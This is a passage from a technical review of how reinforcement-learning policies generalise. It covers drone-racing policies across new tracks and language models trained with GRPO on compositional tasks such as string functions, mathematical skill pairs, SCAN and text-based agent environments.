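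*Environment as Policy* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2024) tested racing policies on six tracks. A policy trained by domain randomisation always completed two and never completed the other four. The paper's own method trained a second policy to move the gates so that the tracks stayed challenging but achievable. The resulting racing policy completed all six.

Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, generated training tracks by drawing smooth curves through space and placing gates along them. They trained a policy on many tracks in parallel and replaced a track once the policy stopped improving on it. The policy succeeded on 69.8 per cent of unseen tracks. The policy from Wang and colleagues succeeded on 2.4 per cent in the same, much more varied test, and policies trained on a single track succeeded on none.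 A single-track policy could crash even when the researchers only added a gate along the route it already flew.

When Green and colleagues placed gates uniformly at random instead of along smooth curves, the policy's best score, defined as success rate divided by lap time, fell by half. Many random layouts are impossible to fly or teach the policy little. Although memory helped the robot hand, here a recurrent policy scored 13 per cent lower than one without memory, probably because the current observation already contained what the policy needed.

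These studies show that policies trained with randomisation and an informative descriptor can generalise to new tracks. They do not withhold particular pairs of values from training while including each value in other pairs, so they do not replace the test by Mitra and colleagues.

### Flying from camera images

Mitra and colleagues also trained policies to fly through a single gate using a simulated camera and a noisy rotation sensor. They held out 24 of the 120 possible combinations of venue (four), gate colour (three), gate (five) and side of approach (two). On the held-out combinations, a network that received the four factors succeeded in 59.4 per cent of trials, compared with 58.3 per cent for one that received only the sensor data. On the training combinations, the rates were 69.8 and 67.8 per cent respectively.

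The small difference makes sense because the camera shows the gate and its surroundings, so naming them adds little. In the full races, by contrast, only the descriptor identified the track. The experiment does not test hiding factors or composing scores, since the researchers used neither in training these networks.

When one venue, a swimming pool, was left out of training entirely, the network with factors succeeded in 36.7 per cent of trials there, compared with 25.0 per cent without factors. This tests a new factor value rather than a new combination. The result is also fragile, because retraining with different schedules and dropout settings gave success rates between 23 and 36 per cent, which includes the rate without factors.

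All of these flights took place in simulation, so they do not show whether a composed plan would survive gusts, delays or errors in estimating the drone's position, and narrow gates leave a margin of only 30 centimetres. Green and colleagues flew their policy on a real drone, where it completed all four test tracks with laps about 7 per cent longer than in simulation, but nobody has yet run the equivalent test for withheld pairs of track and gate size. The racing results also come from 30 held-out gates in six tasks, and gates in the same race are not independent, since one bad turn can make the drone miss several.

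## Language models trained by reinforcement learning on many tasks

A language model trained by reinforcement learning on many tasks is a task-conditioned policy, with the prompt as its task descriptor. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) write this policy as π(a | s, x), where x is the prompt, s is what the model observes and a is the text it produces. For an agent that shops on a simulated website, x describes the product, s is the current page and a is the next action in words. A mathematics problem usually has a single step, in which the model writes a solution and receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

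Many of the studies below use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and an answer with reward r receives the advantage

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the advantage A is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts produces at least one correct answer in 56 per cent of groups of 16, compared with 1.6 per cent for a model that succeeds once in 1,000. The method therefore needs a model that can already solve some of its training problems.

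### What pretraining may have covered

Hill and colleagues trained their instructed agent from scratch, so they knew every verb-object pair it had practised. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, which gives it the skills to earn its first rewards. But nobody can be sure that a combination left out of the reinforcement learning data is new to the model, because it may have appeared in the pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) point out in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that a behaviour that appears after training may have been absent before, or merely rare.

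Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by inventing tasks that no pretraining text contains, or by pretraining a model themselves on known data. They can also sample many answers from the original model and calculate pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. A low pass@k shows that the model seldom finds a solution, but not that its pretraining data contained none. Pass@k also rises with k. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of answering each problem correctly on any attempt would solve about 64 per cent of them within 1,024 attempts.

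### Mathematical skills practised separately

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of mathematical skills and tested it on problems that required both. Each training set had 500 problems for each skill and none that combined them. For example, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the roots of a polynomial, and then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

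Training often greatly improved the separate skills. For example, success at counting the regions formed by rotated polygon diagonals rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13 per cent. But the model improved little or not at all on most combined problems. For the two combinations with the largest gains, the researchers replaced one or both of the practised skills with other mathematical skills. The table gives success on the combined problems in per cent, with two figures where they replaced each skill in turn.

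| Skills practised | Matrix rank and probability | Polygon rotation and letter patterns |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30 | 5 |
| Both relevant skills | 38 | 20 |
| One relevant skill | 35 or 29 | 10 or 7 |
| Neither | 12 | 2 |

Training on both relevant skills gave the best result each time, which suggests the model reused some of what it had learned. But each test had only 20 to 50 problems, so a gain of 8 points is two to four more correct answers.

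The combined problems may also require something that neither skill provides. Sun and colleagues chose problems that the model could not solve by applying the two skills in sequence. In their polynomial example, the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 is x² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that compared the real roots of the two polynomials would not find this divisor. Failure on such a problem could mean that the model cannot combine its skills or that it lacks a third skill.

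### Functions with meaningless names

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used a task with a much simpler rule of combination. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for instance by removing vowels or repeating each character. They gave the functions uninformative names such as func_16, so a model cannot know from pretraining what each one does.

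Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned all 25 functions separately, by training on its own correct solutions to problems that included the definitions. The researchers removed the definitions before this training, so the model had to associate each name with its function. They then trained copies of the model on some of the 25 functions, either singly or in pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), and tested them on the others. The table gives approximate success rates in per cent.

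| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 | 15 |
| Imitating its own correct answers to pairs | 15 | under 3 | – |

The model trained on single functions applied them correctly about 90 per cent of the time. If errors were independent, it would have solved about 81 per cent of the pairs and 73 per cent of the triples, so mistakes in individual steps do not explain its failure. An AI model classified the errors on triples and labelled more than half of this model's answers as ignoring the nesting altogether. After reinforcement learning on pairs, this error disappeared, and the most common error was misapplying a single function.

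In the notation of Wiedemer and colleagues, a model trained on single functions learns the components φ but gets no examples of C, the rule that combines them. In every pair, the output of the inner function becomes the input of the outer one, so training on pairs provides examples of C. The test with two functions is therefore a fair test of recombination for the model trained on pairs. The model trained on single functions must also handle nesting, which its second stage of training did not include.

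The functions' meaningless names rule out prior knowledge of the functions themselves, but the model had probably already learned to nest functions, because nesting is common in the code that language models learn from. The first stage may have taught the model to apply one function and stop, since that worked in every example. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions could then have restored an old ability instead of creating a new one.

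Training on pairs of string functions also helped the model with Countdown, a puzzle in which it combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target value. On puzzles with three numbers, a model that had learned the basics of Countdown succeeded 17 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20 per cent, and adding pairs raised it to 35 per cent. A model that had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely, even after training on pairs.

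### Do combined training tasks explain the disagreement?

Yuan and colleagues argue that Sun and colleagues saw little improvement because the training never rewarded combining skills. Yuan and colleagues' own results with single functions support this, showing the same failure in a task where the skills combine in a simple way.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested the explanation with operations on data structures, such as inserting items into a list and deleting them. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on either single operations or sequences, for the same number of training steps. Training on single operations often improved performance on those operations but gave little or no gain on mixed sequences. Training on sequences greatly improved performance on sequences and preserved or improved it on single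 operations. The pattern was the same for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The contrast was sharpest when a problem split into branches whose results the model had to merge. All versions of the model were almost perfect on single operations, but the one trained on single operations soon fell to nearly zero on whole problems as these got larger. The one trained on whole problems did much better, although it too declined sharply. Because sequences give more practice per problem than single operations, the versions got different amounts of practice despite equal numbers of training steps.

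Training on combined tasks helps only if the model sometimes solves them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems worked well if earlier supervised training had included chains of two, but brought no improvement if it had included only separate problems. The paper describes this as in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. The results may differ because their model practised pairs, which it could sometimes solve from the start, while chains of three to five may have produced almost no correct answers to reinforce.

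*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar effect for chains of four string functions. Direct reinforcement learning left success below 3 per cent. Success was about 40 per cent after supervised training on combinations, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50. With functions that never changed the string's length, the last two figures were 48 and 61 per cent, perhaps partly because the intermediate strings stayed short.

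Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, go further and conclude that supervised examples create the ability to combine skills, while reinforcement learning only maintains it. In their experiments on writing programs, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, a handful of examples without shortcuts was enough to create this ability, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. This may explain why imitation worked so poorly for Yuan and colleagues, who trained their model to imitate any of its own answers that reached the correct result, even if the reasoning was faulty.

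Whether training included combined tasks therefore explains much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that success rates on unseen combinations of programming skills rose from near zero to 60 to 70 per cent after reinforcement learning. It attributes the difference from *OMEGA*'s results to how the skills fit together. A program that simulates both moving and rotating boxes can merge two familiar pieces of code, whereas *OMEGA*'s mathematical problems often require a new idea.

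The pretrained models named in these studies have between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Their failures, like the 2025 results for Qwen2.5-7B, show what particular kinds of training did for fairly small models. These results do not establish a limit for the leading models of late 2026.

### New abilities or a better choice among old answers

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern for chains of one or two functions, where the trained model's advantage shrank as both models made more attempts. On longer chains the advantage grew with more attempts. With five functions, it rose from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024.

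*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) uses four established language tests. In SCAN, a model translates commands into actions, so that "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. In the other three, COGS, GeoQuery and CFQ, it translates sentences or questions into a formal notation. Training already contained combinations, unlike in *OMEGA*, and the tests used new combinations of familiar words and rules. Fu and Liu first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on correct answers, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for exact matches. The table gives success rates in per cent.

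| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, with RL | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| SCAN, new uses of "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new sentence patterns | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| GeoQuery, longer outputs | 43.2 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| CFQ, average of three versions | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

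Every score improved, but most gains were small. The largest was on the SCAN test with longer outputs, which requires extrapolation in length as well as recombination. Giving partial credit for the right words and the right structure made little consistent difference, although it raised Llama's score on that test to 23.4 per cent.

Allowing ten attempts per problem removed almost all of the advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised training. On longer SCAN outputs, supervised Llama solved 23.8 per cent of problems within ten attempts, the same as after reinforcement learning with the exact-match reward. Reinforcement learning had mainly made correct answers more likely to come first. The supervised model's wrong answers also contained more fragments common in the training data, so part of the gain may have come from reducing the model's tendency to copy them.

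Fu and Liu's result is consistent with the gains on long chains of functions, but it shows that training on combined tasks does not always produce such gains. About three quarters of the longer SCAN problems remained unsolved even with ten attempts. One possible reason is that supervised training had already taught the model to solve most of the shorter training problems. When every answer in a group is correct, the advantages are zero, just as when every answer is wrong. SCAN has also been public since 2018, so pretraining may have included some of its examples.

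Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown pretraining data by pretraining a network from scratch on strings and replacement rules. One rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a". The network then had to reduce a long string to a single target letter, and it was rewarded only for the final result. Its answers were limited to a length too short for solving the harder problems one rule at a time.

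Before reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. Abdulsalam and colleagues report that afterwards it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a", which never occurred as a single step in pretraining. Pretraining had already shown the network that steps can follow one another, so it only had to learn to compress such sequences.

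Imitating successful answers worked less well, which may be because imitation doesn't use the wrong answers. Suppose an invalid shortcut appears in 1 of 4 correct answers and 6 of 12 wrong ones. Imitation copies the shortcut along with the rest of the correct answer. Reinforcement learning also uses the wrong answers, and by the advantage formula the shortcut's total advantage is 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, or about −1.7, so training discourages it.

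*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning produced new combinations when a model had first mastered the separate skills. When supervised training had instead taught the combined task directly, without sufficient separate skills, the supervised model matched the reinforcement-learning model if given 32 attempts. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models learned to solve Countdown with unseen arrangements of operations. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, so the structure of a combination mattered as well as its length.

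### Training environments and irrelevant text

Agents often have to work in environments unlike any in their reinforcement learning data. Liu and colleagues asked which training environments best preserve an agent's performance in other environments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four text environments at a time and tested it in the others. In WebShop the agent finds a product, in Sokoban it pushes a box to a target, in ALFWorld it does household tasks, and in SciWorld it carries out laboratory experiments.

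They measured information richness by the average number of characters in an observation, and planning complexity by the average number of steps in an episode. Failed episodes counted as 50 steps, so the planning measure also reflects how often the agent failed.

| Environment | Characters per observation | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 |
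| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 |

Training in SciWorld or Sokoban, which score fairly high on both measures, best preserved performance in other environments. Realism mattered less, since Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, did well and the more realistic ALFWorld came last. Only four environments were compared, so many other differences between them could explain this ranking, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative.

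They therefore changed one of the two properties directly. In about half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant text to the observations, such as a remark that the wall is blue or a description of a monitor showing a random shopping page. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. This is a textual form of domain randomisation, like the random wall colours in the corridor example.

The table shows success rates (in per cent) for a model that had first received supervised training on episodes from every environment except Sokoban.

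| Trained in | Tested in | Before RL | After ordinary RL | After RL with irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | WebShop | 38.3 | 30.5 | 30.3 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | 14.1 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| ALFWorld | SciWorld | 18.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | 21.9 | 17.0 | 25.8 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | 14.1 | 9.0 | 11.8 |
| WebShop | SciWorld | 18.0 | 13.8 | 15.5 |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | 21.9 | 20.0 | 20.8 |
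| Sokoban | WebShop | 38.3 | 34.0 | 37.0 |
| Sokoban | SciWorld | 18.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |

Liu and colleagues ran six more comparisons with a model trained without the supervised stage. Across all 15 comparisons, adding irrelevant text raised success in the unfamiliar environment in 11 and lowered it in three, with an average gain of about 3 percentage points. Performance in the training environment changed little. But in 14 of the 15, the agent still did worse in the unfamiliar environment than before reinforcement learning, so the added text mostly reduced the loss caused by specialised training.

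The researchers conclude that richer observations cause better generalisation, but the added text made observations both longer and more varied, and the experiment does not separate these effects. ALFWorld had the shortest observations and the smallest average gain of the three training environments, although it should have gained the most if length were responsible. Adding the same irrelevant text in every episode would show how much of the benefit comes from variation.

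The tasks covered in the supervised stage also affected what the agent retained. Without that stage, training in Sokoban lowered success in WebShop from 34.4 to 15.0 per cent. When the stage included WebShop episodes, success fell only from 38.3 to 34.0 per cent. The supervised data did not include Sokoban, and the supervised stage made retention there worse. Training in WebShop lowered success in Sokoban from 14.1 to 9.0 per cent with the supervised stage but left it almost unchanged without it.

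Writing out its reasoning before each action also helped the agent. After the supervised stage and training in ALFWorld, an agent that reasoned this way succeeded in 30.5 per cent of WebShop tasks, compared with 1.0 per cent for one trained to act directly. In some training environments, the agent that acted directly did as well or better, so the difference would not have been visible in scores there. Like the new worlds in the SIMA 2 tests, these environments differ in too many ways at once to test particular combinations of factors.
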